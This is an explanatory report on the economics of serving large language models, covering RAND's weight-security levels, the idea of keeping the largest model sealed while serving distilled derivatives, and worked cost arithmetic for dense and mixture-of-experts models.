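# Serving costs and the case for deploying smaller models while the largest stays sealed

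## Serving a model, and the proposal to keep the strongest one sealed

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models at great expense and then run them for customers, which is called serving, or inference. Serving occupies scarce hardware, and developers often sell access to models smaller than the largest they have built. It also puts copies of a model on many machines, and a thief needs to steal only one copy. For these reasons, a developer might keep its most capable model on a few isolated machines, use it to train smaller models, and let customers use only the smaller ones. How much this would cost the developer depends on what serving involves.

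### From a prompt to an answer

Training produces a model's parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers that hold what the model has learned. The surrounding program is short by comparison, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. RAND, a US policy research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills one terabyte. An AI accelerator, the specialised chip that does the computing, has at most a few hundred gigabytes of fast memory, so the developer splits such a model across several accelerators that work as one machine.

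When a customer sends a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words (about four tokens for every three words). The model then processes all the prompt's tokens together, a phase called prefill. At each layer, it computes two sets of numbers for every token, the keys and the values, which let it use information from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The system stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

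The system then writes the answer, a stage called decode. It passes the newest token through every layer, looks up the rest of the text in the KV cache, and computes a probability for each token that could follow. It picks one, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and repeats the process. An answer of 500 tokens usually takes about 500 such rounds.

Every round uses the weights, so they must stay in the accelerators' fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for as long as the service runs. The KV cache is stored there too. Requests batched in the same round can share one set of weights, but each needs its own KV cache. The time spent moving all this data strongly affects the price of a token. A serving copy is a full set of weights loaded on machines that answer customers. One group of accelerators can handle only a limited number of requests, so a popular service runs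 many serving copies at once.

A large model can also help make a smaller one. In distillation, as the data company Snorkel AI describes it, a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs, such as its written answers or the probabilities it gave each possible next token. The aim is a student that keeps the teacher's accuracy on a chosen task and runs faster or more cheaply. A derivative is any served model that a developer made with the help of a larger one, usually by distillation.

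### What a thief gains, and RAND's five levels

Stealing a model's weights saves the thief nearly all the cost of making them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research described how his group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars.

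RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It catalogued 38 ways to obtain model weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. For each class, it defined a security level and listed the minimum measures a system at that level should have.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
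|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and logs; encryption of the weights as a best effort |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage on dedicated devices; staff access only through interfaces that resist copying |
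| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

RAND meant the levels to help calibrate expectations and said they were not a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

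AI companies do not publish where they stand on this scale. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, estimated in her talk *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps working on parts of SL4. She added that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 does not allow. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme with the same goal.

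### Why serving multiplies the places to steal from

Starting at SL2, RAND advises developers to bring all copies of the weights onto a limited number of systems that they monitor and control, because many other protections depend on this. Extra, less secure copies are one of the 38 routes on RAND's list, and a single such copy can undo otherwise comprehensive defences. At SL3, RAND advises developers to also cut the number of people with authorised access. Some experts wanted that number down to the low tens, while others thought so drastic a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

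Serving a model makes it harder to isolate. RAND distinguished five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, a public API (the interface through which customers' software sends requests), and installation on another organisation's premises. Customers expect a public API to be available at all hours, which RAND noted limits how far a developer can isolate the model behind it. According to *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a defence for weights in accelerator memory, inference has to spread over rented accelerators, shared data centres and distant locations. The served weights also stay the same over millions of requests, which gives attackers a fixed target but makes the weights easier for software to protect. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* covers only data centres that have a single owner and tenant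 and are used solely for training, and warns that functions such as inference greatly complicate the problem.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each serving copy has a one in a thousand chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 copies is stolen is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. Real copies are not independent, because those in one hall share guards, staff and software. A single flaw may expose all of them, so one more rack in the same hall adds little risk. A copy in a rented facility abroad adds much more, because it brings a new landlord and new staff. The number of separate sites, operators and people therefore matters more than the number of copies.

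Attackers can also extract information from a model without reaching the machines that run it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker can, given time, recover approximate weights or details of the architecture through the API. An outsider can also distil a model by collecting its answers. Both kinds of attack require only that the developer serve the model, even if it does so from one well-guarded building. RAND recorded wide uncertainty among its experts about how feasible these attacks are.

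A developer could respond by guarding the serving copies better. One method is confidential computing, in which hardware shields data from the rest of the machine while the processor works on it. Anthropic has published design principles for an inference service that uses it to protect customers' data, the weights, or both. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a more drastic design, in which trained models run in purpose-built SL5 facilities. RAND says that organisations can build these now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses. Both approaches keep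 the strongest model in service, whereas sealing would withdraw it.

### How close existing proposals come

The 2024 description of SL5 already includes part of this idea, since weights sit on a completely isolated network "except for production use". RAND called for more research into how a developer could serve customers at that level. In 2025, Thiergart described whether inference could continue at all under SL5 as an open question.

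*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the Task Force, gives the most detailed plan for isolation. It describes a network with no outside connections, on which a developer would build, train and internally use its most sensitive models. Systems could touch those models' weights directly only inside "weight enclaves" on this network. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would also slow any attempt to copy the weights out, because the files are so large. At an illustrative cap of one megabit per second, sending one terabyte would take about 93 days.

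This is close to a sealed model, but the authors have a different reason for it. They expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automated research inside the company and less from serving customers, so their case does not depend on customers being content with a derivative model. They also count a protected model's outputs among the assets to guard, since an adversary could distil a model from them.

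Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. One, a PhD student, predicted that companies would train a base model and not release it, but "they will distill it themselves to their cheaper models", both because serving the original would be uneconomical and because outsiders could distil from it. The student was predicting what companies would do for their own reasons, and was concerned about imitation through the API, with no mention of stolen weights. Another interviewee, a startup founder, took the opposite view, that holding a model back is expensive for companies that have to show investors growing revenue.

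Outsiders would have trouble checking whether the forecast has come true. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists questions for developers, including whether their internal and public models are distilled variants of each other. RAND's 2024 report mentions distillation as a defence only in a list of measures it left out because there was little evidence that they worked.

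The complete argument, in which ordinary commercial pressure makes sealing cheap, appears to have no single author.

### The argument in four premises

A sealed teacher is a developer's most capable model, kept on a few isolated machines and used to train the models that customers get, but never served itself. A thief who broke into the serving machines would steal only a derivative model trained by the teacher. That would still be a loss, so sealing protects only the capabilities that the derivative lacks. Sealing does not protect trade secrets either. A later RAND report points out that a developer can centralise weights, but the know-how behind them is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

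The case that a developer could do this at little extra cost rests on four premises.

1. **Large models cost much more to serve than small ones.** The comparison is between models that answer the same requests, on hardware suited to each.
2. **Developers therefore prefer to serve smaller models.** Even a developer with no fear of theft would put derivatives on most or all of the machines that face customers.
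3. **Derivatives keep most of the commercial value.** Customers who would have paid for the teacher will pay nearly as much, in total, for a model trained with its help.
4. **The teacher's remaining work fits on a few isolated machines.** That work includes producing training material for the derivatives, along with anything else the developer still needs its best model to do.

If all four premises hold, sealing the teacher costs the developer little compared with what it would have done anyway. The developer gives up the profit it would have made by serving the teacher, and it pays to run the teacher in isolation. The first three premises are meant to show that the lost profit is small, and the fourth is meant to show that isolation adds little expense.

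Whether sealing the largest model loses sales depends on how strongly one reads the second premise. If developers would not offer that model to customers at all, sealing it loses none. If they would only send most of their traffic to smaller models, some customers would still be paying for the largest one. The third premise must then hold for those customers, meaning that they would accept a derivative instead without taking much of their business elsewhere.

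## How model size sets the cost and speed of each token

The first of the four premises, that large models cost much more to serve than small ones, can largely be checked with arithmetic about decode, the stage in which a model writes its answer token by token. Decode takes up most of the running time in many applications, and its speed usually depends more on how fast the accelerators can read their memory than on how fast they can calculate.

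### The time and cost of one step

In each step of decode, the accelerators produce one new token for every request in the batch. They read the weights and the KV caches out of HBM, and they multiply and add. A chip can do both at once, fetching the next weights while it calculates with the last ones, so the slower activity sets the pace. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from NVIDIA Research of the highest speeds that hardware allows, calculate the step time this way:

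step time = the larger of (arithmetic time, reading time) + communication delay

arithmetic time = 2 × N × B ÷ C

reading time = (W + B × K) ÷ M

N is the number of active parameters, which in a dense model means all of them, and B is the batch size. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. C is the number of operations the whole system can do per second. W is the size of the weights in bytes, K is the size of one request's KV cache, and M is the system's memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read per second. Chips that share a model have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and the communication delay is the time they spend waiting while this happens.

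The cost follows directly. A system costs its owner the same per second whether it is busy or idle, and each step yields B tokens:

cost per token = price of the system per second × step time ÷ B

Each step takes at least as long as reading the model's weights. Even if only one customer is waiting, the chips must read every weight of a dense model once per token, which takes W ÷ M, where W is the size of the weights in bytes and M is the chips' combined memory bandwidth. A developer can reduce this minimum time by spreading the model over more chips, which raises M, or by storing each weight in fewer bits, which reduces W.

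Batching lets many requests share each read of the model's weights. Davies and colleagues calculated the effect for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on eight idealised chips with about 4,000 tokens of text per request. A lone user could get 86 tokens per second. With the memory full of requests, each user would get 43, but the whole system would produce about 17,000, roughly 200 times as many as with one user.

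Measured gains are smaller. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues on NVIDIA's A800 chips, in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. The cost would have fallen by a factor of six if the extra requests hadn't slowed each step. Because the experiment started at 8 requests, it missed the range where the cost per token falls fastest, as the first few requests are added to a machine that would otherwise serve one.

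### What limits the batch

Arithmetic is one of two limits on how large a developer can usefully make the batch. It grows with every request, while the time spent reading the weights stays the same. The two take equal time when B = C × (bytes per weight) ÷ (2 × M), where B is the number of requests in the batch, C is the chip's operations per second and M is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The number of parameters cancels out, so for dense models this critical batch size depends on the chip and the number format, and a small model needs as large a batch as a big one. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts it at 240 requests for Google's TPU v5e chip. Beyond that point, a larger batch makes everyone wait longer and saves little.

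The other limit is the KV cache, and it often comes first. Each cache takes up memory, and the chips must read it at every step. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this part of the work stays limited by memory bandwidth whatever the batch size, because no two requests share a cache. How To Scale Your Model gives its size as

KV cache = 2 × bytes per number × numbers per head × key-value heads × layers × tokens

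where the 2 stands for keys and values, and a head is one of several units within a layer that look up earlier text in parallel. For Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, a text of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 GB. Four such texts take up more room than the model's own 26 GB of weights. On eight TPU v5e chips, memory runs out at about 16 requests, far short of the critical 240. The textbook then supposes a cache one fifth the size, which a developer can get by letting several heads share keys and values. The same chips can now hold 64 requests, and their best total output rises from about 790 to 3,760 tokens per second. Meta's later Llama models adopted this kind of sharing.

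### Two dense models on the same hardware

This section compares two imaginary dense models, one with 400 billion parameters and one with 4 trillion, both stored at 8 bits (one byte) per weight. The hardware is a server with eight chips of the NVIDIA H100, a 2022 accelerator. According to NVIDIA, each chip has 80 GB of HBM and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. NVIDIA also lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure relies on a shortcut for weights with many zeros, and the University of Tübingen's *H100* says the figure halves without it. One server therefore has 640 GB of memory, reads 26.8 terabytes per second and does about 15,800 trillion operations per second.

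The example takes its price and communication delay from Erdil (2025), *Inference Economics of Language Models*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI. Erdil assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour, or $16 per hour for the server. He counted four exchanges between chips in every layer. His formulas give each exchange a delay of about 13 millionths of a second within one server and 28 millionths across eight servers, including the time to start the next calculation.

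The smaller model has 120 layers and the larger 210, in line with Erdil's rule of thumb that layer count grows with the fourth root of parameter count. Each request carries about 8,000 tokens. The KV cache for each request takes about 2 GB in the smaller model and about 3.5 GB in the larger, which has more layers. These estimates are scaled down from the figure that Davies and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 405B.

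The larger model's 4,000 GB of weights would just fit on seven servers. The example uses eight, which leaves more room for requests and divides the work evenly.

| | 400 billion, one server | 400 billion, two servers | 4 trillion, eight servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 400 GB | 400 GB | 4,000 GB |
| Memory left for KV caches | 240 GB | 880 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Requests that fit | 120 | 440 | 320 |
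| Rent per hour | $16 | $32 | $128 |
| Time to read the weights | 15 ms | 7 ms | 19 ms |
| Communication delay per step | 6 ms | 9 ms | 24 ms |
| Fastest speed, one request | 47 tokens/s | 62 tokens/s | 24 tokens/s |
| Cost per million tokens, 1 request | $94 | $143 | $1,500 |
| Cost per million tokens, 100 requests | $1.30 | $1.80 | $16 |
| Cost per million tokens, 300 requests | does not fit | $0.80 | $5.60 |

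Reading ten times as many weights takes the larger model only slightly longer than the smaller model needs on one server, because the extra servers it requires also bring extra bandwidth. What slows it down is communication. It has more layers, and its chips have to exchange results across slower links between servers. (Racks that connect 72 chips at full speed change this part of the sum.)

The developer could avoid most of those exchanges by giving each server an eighth of the layers and passing every token from one server to the next, which engineers call pipelining. But then only one server works on a given token at a time, so the bandwidth of the other seven doesn't make the customer's response any faster. In the example, the speed would drop to about 6 tokens per second.

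With each model on its cheapest set-up shown, the larger one costs 16 times as much per token for a single request, 12 times for 100 requests and 7 times for 300. The gap narrows because the KV caches account for a growing share of the work, and they differ much less between the two models than the weights do. So if both models are dense and have plenty of customers, ten times the parameters means very roughly ten times the cost per token.

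To cost less than $10 per million tokens, the smaller model needs about 10 requests in progress at all times, while the larger one needs about 160. Renting the hardware for one serving copy costs about $140,000 a year for the smaller model and $1.1 million for the larger, however few people use it. A developer with a popular product can easily get enough requests to fill the larger model's hardware. A model that only a few specialists want might never get enough, unless the developer makes customers wait so that requests can accumulate.

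The example understates the larger model's cost because it counts the fixed delay of each exchange but not the time needed to send the data, which grows with the batch. By a rough estimate using Erdil's equations, sending the data would add about 30 milliseconds to the larger model's step at 300 requests and raise its cost from $5.60 to over $9. The smaller model's cost would also rise, but by a smaller proportion.

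Rent for the same chip also varies. CodeSOTA's *H100 SXM* (2026) found hourly prices from $1.65 to $6.88 in April 2026. A higher or lower rent changes every cost in the table by the same proportion, so the ratio between the models stays the same.

### Erdil's model of speed against cost

A developer can serve the same model faster by paying more per token. Erdil's paper calculates this trade-off from the model's design, the length of the text and the properties of the chip. He assumes that an H100 sustains 70 per cent of its advertised arithmetic speed and 75 per cent of its memory bandwidth. He also accounts for the speed of the links within and between servers and the fixed delays of starting a calculation or a data transfer. His program then tries many combinations of batch size and number of chips and keeps the cheapest for each speed. The result is a curve of cost per token against speed,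 on which any increase in speed raises the cost.

At the slow end of the curve, large batches make good use of the hardware. To go faster, the developer adds chips and shrinks the batch, so each token accounts for a larger share of the system's cost. Eventually, speed reaches a limit that more spending on that hardware can't raise.

A simplified version of the model shows why the maximum exists. Suppose that n chips share a dense model. The time to read the weights falls in proportion to 1/n. The communication delay grows roughly with the square root of n, because the chips can be arranged in a grid and each exchange runs along one row or column. The step time is then about

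a × √n + b ÷ n

where a grows with the number of layers and b is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. Adding chips helps until the delay grows faster than the reading time shrinks. At the best n, the step time is proportional to a^(2/3) × b^(1/3).

The time b is proportional to the number of parameters and inversely proportional to the bandwidth of one chip. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the parameter count, as Erdil assumed, then a^(2/3) grows with the sixth root of the parameter count and b^(1/3) with its cube root. Because the exponents 1/6 and 1/3 add up to 1/2, the shortest possible step time grows with the square root of the parameter count. It also shrinks with the cube root of memory bandwidth. The shortest step for a dense model with ten times as many parameters is therefore about 3.2 times as long, and doubling the bandwidth shortens the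 step by only about a fifth.

Erdil checked the square-root rule against measurements by Pope and colleagues at Google on three versions of PaLM, a family of dense models. The best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Given the smallest version's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The rule also roughly matched the speeds at which companies served Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in 2024. Erdil cautioned against reading too much into the fit, since the simplified model behind the rule leaves out several effects that happen to cancel.

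His evidence on bandwidth comes from Groq's chips, which have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an NVIDIA H100. The fastest service on Groq's chips was two to three times as fast as the fastest on NVIDIA's, which is close to the cube root of 24 (about 2.9).

To predict which point on the curve a company would choose, Erdil assumed that customers value a token in proportion to its speed raised to some power. A power of about 3 fitted the 2024 market, and he used 4 for his main results. At 8 bits per weight, Erdil's model predicted that a company would serve Llama 3 70B at 107 tokens per second for $0.27 per million tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B at 61 tokens per second for $1.31. The 405B model has 5.8 times the parameters, cost 4.9 times as much per token, and ran a little over half as fast. This agrees well with the worked example, though Erdil's full model is far more detailed.

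Those results assume speculative decoding, in which a small model quickly proposes the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single step. The large model accepts each token with a probability that depends on how likely the token was under both models, and replaces the first one it rejects. Each possible answer is then exactly as likely as it would be if the large model had generated it alone.

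If the small model proposes g tokens and each has an independent chance p of being accepted, Erdil puts the average number of tokens gained per check at (1 − p^g) ÷ (1 − p). With p at 80 per cent and five proposals, that is about 3.4. In his model, the technique doubled the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per weight, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost rose only from $6.54 to $7.33. This somewhat weakens the case against large models, though it does not remove their arithmetic or their need for memory.

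The 16-bit figures are several times higher than the $1.31 for the same model at 8 bits, a bigger gap than halving the size of the weights would explain. Erdil weighted speed differently in the two calculations, so they are not strictly comparable. But the model's weights take up 810 GB at 16 bits, too much for a server with 640 GB of memory, and only 405 GB at 8 bits. He found that reducing precision helps most when it lets a model fit within a memory limit, such as that of a single chip or server. So a modest increase in size can be expensive if the model then needs a second server.

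### Prompts and long texts

Memory bandwidth limits prefill much less than decode. Processing a thousand-token prompt uses each read of the weights as efficiently as decoding a batch of a thousand requests. Arithmetic therefore limits prefill speed, and the cost is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, even with few customers.

Erdil estimated that Llama 3 70B used about 17 per cent of an H100's arithmetic capacity in decode and could use 50 per cent or more in prefill. He concluded that input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens, which was roughly how OpenAI priced GPT-4o in 2024.

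Long texts make decode far more expensive for both models, because the KV cache grows with every token. If each request in the worked example carried 64,000 tokens of text, 40 requests would cost about $6 per million output tokens on the smaller model and $42 on the larger. The ratio between the two costs stays about the same.

That holds because the two imaginary models share a design. With different designs, a smaller model can cost more to serve. Erdil compared Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, with DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 671 billion. Mistral's cache uses about 360 KB per token, so at 100,000 tokens the chips must read 36 GB per request at every step. That reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens at his prices. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 KB per token, and Erdil expected the model to be around six times cheaper for long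 texts served slowly. For inputs as long as whole books or large programs, the design of the cache can matter more than the number of parameters.

### Where real systems fall short

These calculations assume that the software wastes none of the hardware's capacity. How To Scale Your Model says that the time to read the weights is often within a factor of 1.5 of the true step time, unless the batch is large or the chips communicate a lot. Both exceptions tend to apply to large dense models in commercial service.

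Total output falls further below its limit. In *Inference Arithmetic*, Finn used public benchmarks of Llama 70B on various accelerators to show that real systems reach 20 to 50 per cent of their theoretical peak. He blamed imperfect programs, poor scheduling and communication that does not overlap with other work. Finn's company, Doubleword, sells slower, cheaper large-batch processing, so it gains from showing that ordinary services leave capacity unused, but others can check the benchmarks.

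The shortfall also affects comparisons between models. If a large model reached 20 per cent of its peak and a small one 50 per cent, the cost gap would be two and a half times wider than the formulas suggest. The gap can also be narrower. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one request at a time. They used 81 per cent of the memory bandwidth on the L4, a slow and inexpensive NVIDIA chip, but only 27 per cent on the H100.

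A plausible reason is that an H100 reads the weights of such a small model very quickly, so the fixed delays around each reading take up most of the step. A larger model's weights would take longer to read, so the delays would take up a smaller share. A developer who moves to a very small model may therefore gain less speed from a fast chip than the formulas predict, although the test used a single request and provides little evidence about large batches.

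Communication is the least certain part of the comparison. In the idealised calculations of Davies and colleagues, 128 chips could serve Llama 3.1 405B to one user at 776 tokens per second. Erdil's maximum for the same model was 122 tokens per second, on 48 H100s with speculative decoding. Most of the difference comes from the assumed communication delay. Davies and colleagues allowed 1.5 millionths of a second for an exchange among many chips, based on the fastest specialised hardware, while Erdil started from 6.8 millionths for NVIDIA's standard software and added more for distance. Better networks could therefore reduce the speed penalty for large models. They would lower the cost less at large batches, where reading from memory and arithmetic take up more of each step.

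Neither study allows much for changing demand. Erdil calculates costs as if enough requests were always waiting to fill the chosen batch. A service that has to be ready for its busiest hour will have unused capacity at night but pay the same rent for its machines.

### Speed as a separate product

Developers now let customers choose between faster output and lower cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a standard price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fast mode costs twice as much, $16 and $80, and is up to 2.5 times as fast. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the faster service runs the same model in a configuration that puts speed ahead of cost, so answer quality stays the same. Anthropic recommends it for interactive work such as live debugging, and the standard mode for long autonomous tasks and bulk processing.

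Anthropic does not explain how fast mode works. It may use smaller batches, but those alone may not be enough. In the worked example, cutting the batch on one server from 100 requests to one raises the smaller model's speed only from 35 to 47 tokens per second. To reach 2.5 times the speed, a developer would probably also have to spread the model over more chips, use speculative decoding more heavily or run it on faster hardware.

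The prices also suggest that Erdil overestimates how much customers value speed. If the value of a token rose with the cube of its speed, as Erdil assumes, a token at 2.5 times the speed would be worth more than 15 times as much, and everyone would pay double for it. Yet Anthropic still sells both modes. For a customer who turns down the full 2.5-fold speed at twice the price, a token's value must rise with speed to a power of less than about 0.8. Many customers evidently care more about cost, perhaps because they run long jobs that nobody is watching.

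The premium for speed also varies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that an earlier fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, also offered 2.5 times the speed but cost up to six times the standard rate. Prices include a profit margin that depends on the market, so the drop from six times to two may reflect cheaper methods, more competition or both. Providers can sell the same weights at two prices on the same day, so the price per token is weak evidence of a model's size.

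## Sparse models and why cheap tokens do not require small weights

Both models in the worked example are dense, but many of the largest models with published designs are sparse. They store far more parameters than they use for any one token, so the cost of running a model is a weaker guide to how much a thief could take.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention uses the KV cache to bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that one network with many, which engineers call experts, and runs only a few of them per token. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a study from Amazon, describe a typical design:

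1. The token arrives as a list of several thousand numbers. A small component, the router, compares this list with a learned list for each expert and gives every expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. The system adds a correction that favours experts which received too few tokens during training, and picks the experts with the highest totals.
3. Each of those experts processes the token. The rest do nothing for it.
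4. The layer adds the experts' outputs together, weighting each by its share of the original scores.

If four experts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the top two run, the output is 0.6 times the first expert's result plus 0.4 times the second's. Many models also have a shared expert that runs for every token. The next layer has its own router and experts, so the token gets a new selection there. Without the correction, routers tend to overuse a few experts, which makes training unstable and wastes the others.

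Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how sparse these models can be. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts in nearly every layer, of which 16, or under 2 per cent, run for each token, plus two shared ones. The share of all parameters used per token is higher, at 3.7 per cent, because attention and the shared experts always run.

### Experts on many chips

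In a 2026 blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX and used to design chips at Google, explained how developers spread such a model across chips. They put different experts on different chips, so 256 experts might occupy 64 chips of a 72-chip rack, four to a chip. Every chip also runs a copy of the router for its own share of the requests. In each layer, the router sends a token's numbers to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and those chips send their results back. The chosen experts change from token to token, so any chip may have to exchange data with any other.

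Sending tokens to experts produces a lot of traffic. In Kimi K3, each expert's input and output are lists of 3,584 numbers. At one byte per number, sending a token to 16 experts and collecting the results moves about 115 KB per layer, or over 10 MB across all layers. A step that serves 2,000 requests moves about 21 GB.

Within a rack, switches connect every chip to every other at full speed. Pope estimated that the links between racks run at about an eighth of that speed. If a layer's experts are split across two racks, about half the traffic crosses the slower links, so he concluded that the size of a rack limits the size of an expert layer. For a similar reason, Moonshot, publishing as Kimi (2026), recommends systems of 64 or more accelerators for K3.

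A developer can still use several racks by pipelining, which puts different layers on each rack. Each token then crosses each boundary between racks only once, as a list of 7,168 numbers in K3's case. That is a sixteenth of the traffic within one expert layer. Patel pointed out that Kimi's recent designs let a layer draw on the outputs of layers further back, which makes such a split harder to program.

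### The 4-trillion-parameter model made sparse

Suppose the 4-trillion-parameter model runs only 32 of the 256 experts in each layer, so each token uses 500 billion parameters, an eighth of the total. The arithmetic falls from 8 trillion operations per token to 1 trillion, but the weights still take up 4,000 GB, so the developer still needs eight H100 servers.

Memory reading falls only while there are few requests. One request needs 500 GB of weights per step, but the next one mostly picks other experts, and the chips have to read those too. If requests choose independently and use all experts equally, then

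share of experts read = 1 − (1 − K ÷ E)^B

where K of the layer's E experts run for each token and B is the batch size. With 32 of 256, ten requests already need 74 per cent of the experts and 35 requests need 99 per cent. Kimi K3, with 16 of 896, reaches 99 per cent at about 250 requests. The saving lasts somewhat longer if customers ask similar things, because their tokens may share experts. Speculative decoding shortens it, since each proposed token brings its own selection.

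The table adds the sparse model to the earlier comparison. To keep the calculation simple, it treats attention as sparse too. It assumes the 400-billion-parameter model runs on one server or two, whichever is cheaper.

| | 4 trillion, dense | 4 trillion, sparse | 400 billion, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored | 4,000 GB | 4,000 GB | 400 GB |
| Operations per token | 8 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.8 trillion |
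| Weights read per step, 1 request | 4,000 GB | 500 GB | 400 GB |
| Weights read per step, 100 requests | 4,000 GB | 4,000 GB | 400 GB |
| Cost per million tokens, 1 request | $1,500 | $920 | $94 |
| Cost per million tokens, 100 requests | $16 | $16 | $1.30 |
| Cost per million tokens, 300 requests | $5.60 | $5.60 | $0.80 |
| Cost per million tokens, 2,000 requests, compressed caches | $2.70 | $0.83 | $0.26 |

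At 100 and 300 requests, sparsity saves nothing in decode, because the chips still read all the weights and that reading limits speed. The critical batch size, above which arithmetic becomes the limit, is about 295 for a dense model on this hardware. For a sparse model, it is that number times the ratio of total to active parameters, or about 2,400 here. Pope gives the same rule of thumb, 300 times the ratio. He said that it had stayed fairly stable over several generations of NVIDIA chips, and that developers often use batches two or three times larger in practice.

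Eight H100 servers have room for only 320 requests at 3.5 GB of cache each. The last row therefore assumes caches of 0.5 GB for the large models and 0.3 GB for the small one, similar to what DeepSeek-V3 achieves through compression. It also ignores the time to send data between chips, which would be the main bottleneck on separate H100 servers at that batch size. Under these generous assumptions, the sparse model costs less than a third as much as the dense one. It still costs three times as much as the 400-billion-parameter model, although it needs only a quarter more arithmetic.

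Prefill benefits from sparsity much sooner, because arithmetic limits its speed even with few customers. The sparse model can process long prompts for close to an eighth of the cost, which matters for customers who send long documents and want short answers.

Sparsity therefore suits developers with many customers. Kimi K3 stores 27 times as many parameters as it uses per token, so by Pope's rule it needs about 8,000 simultaneous requests on one system before arithmetic becomes the limit. A batch of 2,000 produces about 128,000 tokens per second. Pope estimated that this was roughly a thousandth of the traffic Google had announced for its Gemini models.

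### What sparsity costs in quality

Sarkar and colleagues trained sparse models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. They then fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

loss = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β + c ÷ (1 − S)^λ + j ÷ ((1 − S)^δ × N^γ × G^η) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and S the share of parameters inactive for each token. G describes how finely the developer divides the experts. At G = 4, each expert is a quarter as wide as the feed-forward network it replaces. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their results.

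They adapted the formula from *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar et al., 2025). The first two terms fall as the model and its training data grow, the third penalises sparsity, and the fourth makes part of that penalty depend on the model's size. The exact form is unsettled, as *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that a formula with more factors fitted its own experiments better than Abnar's.

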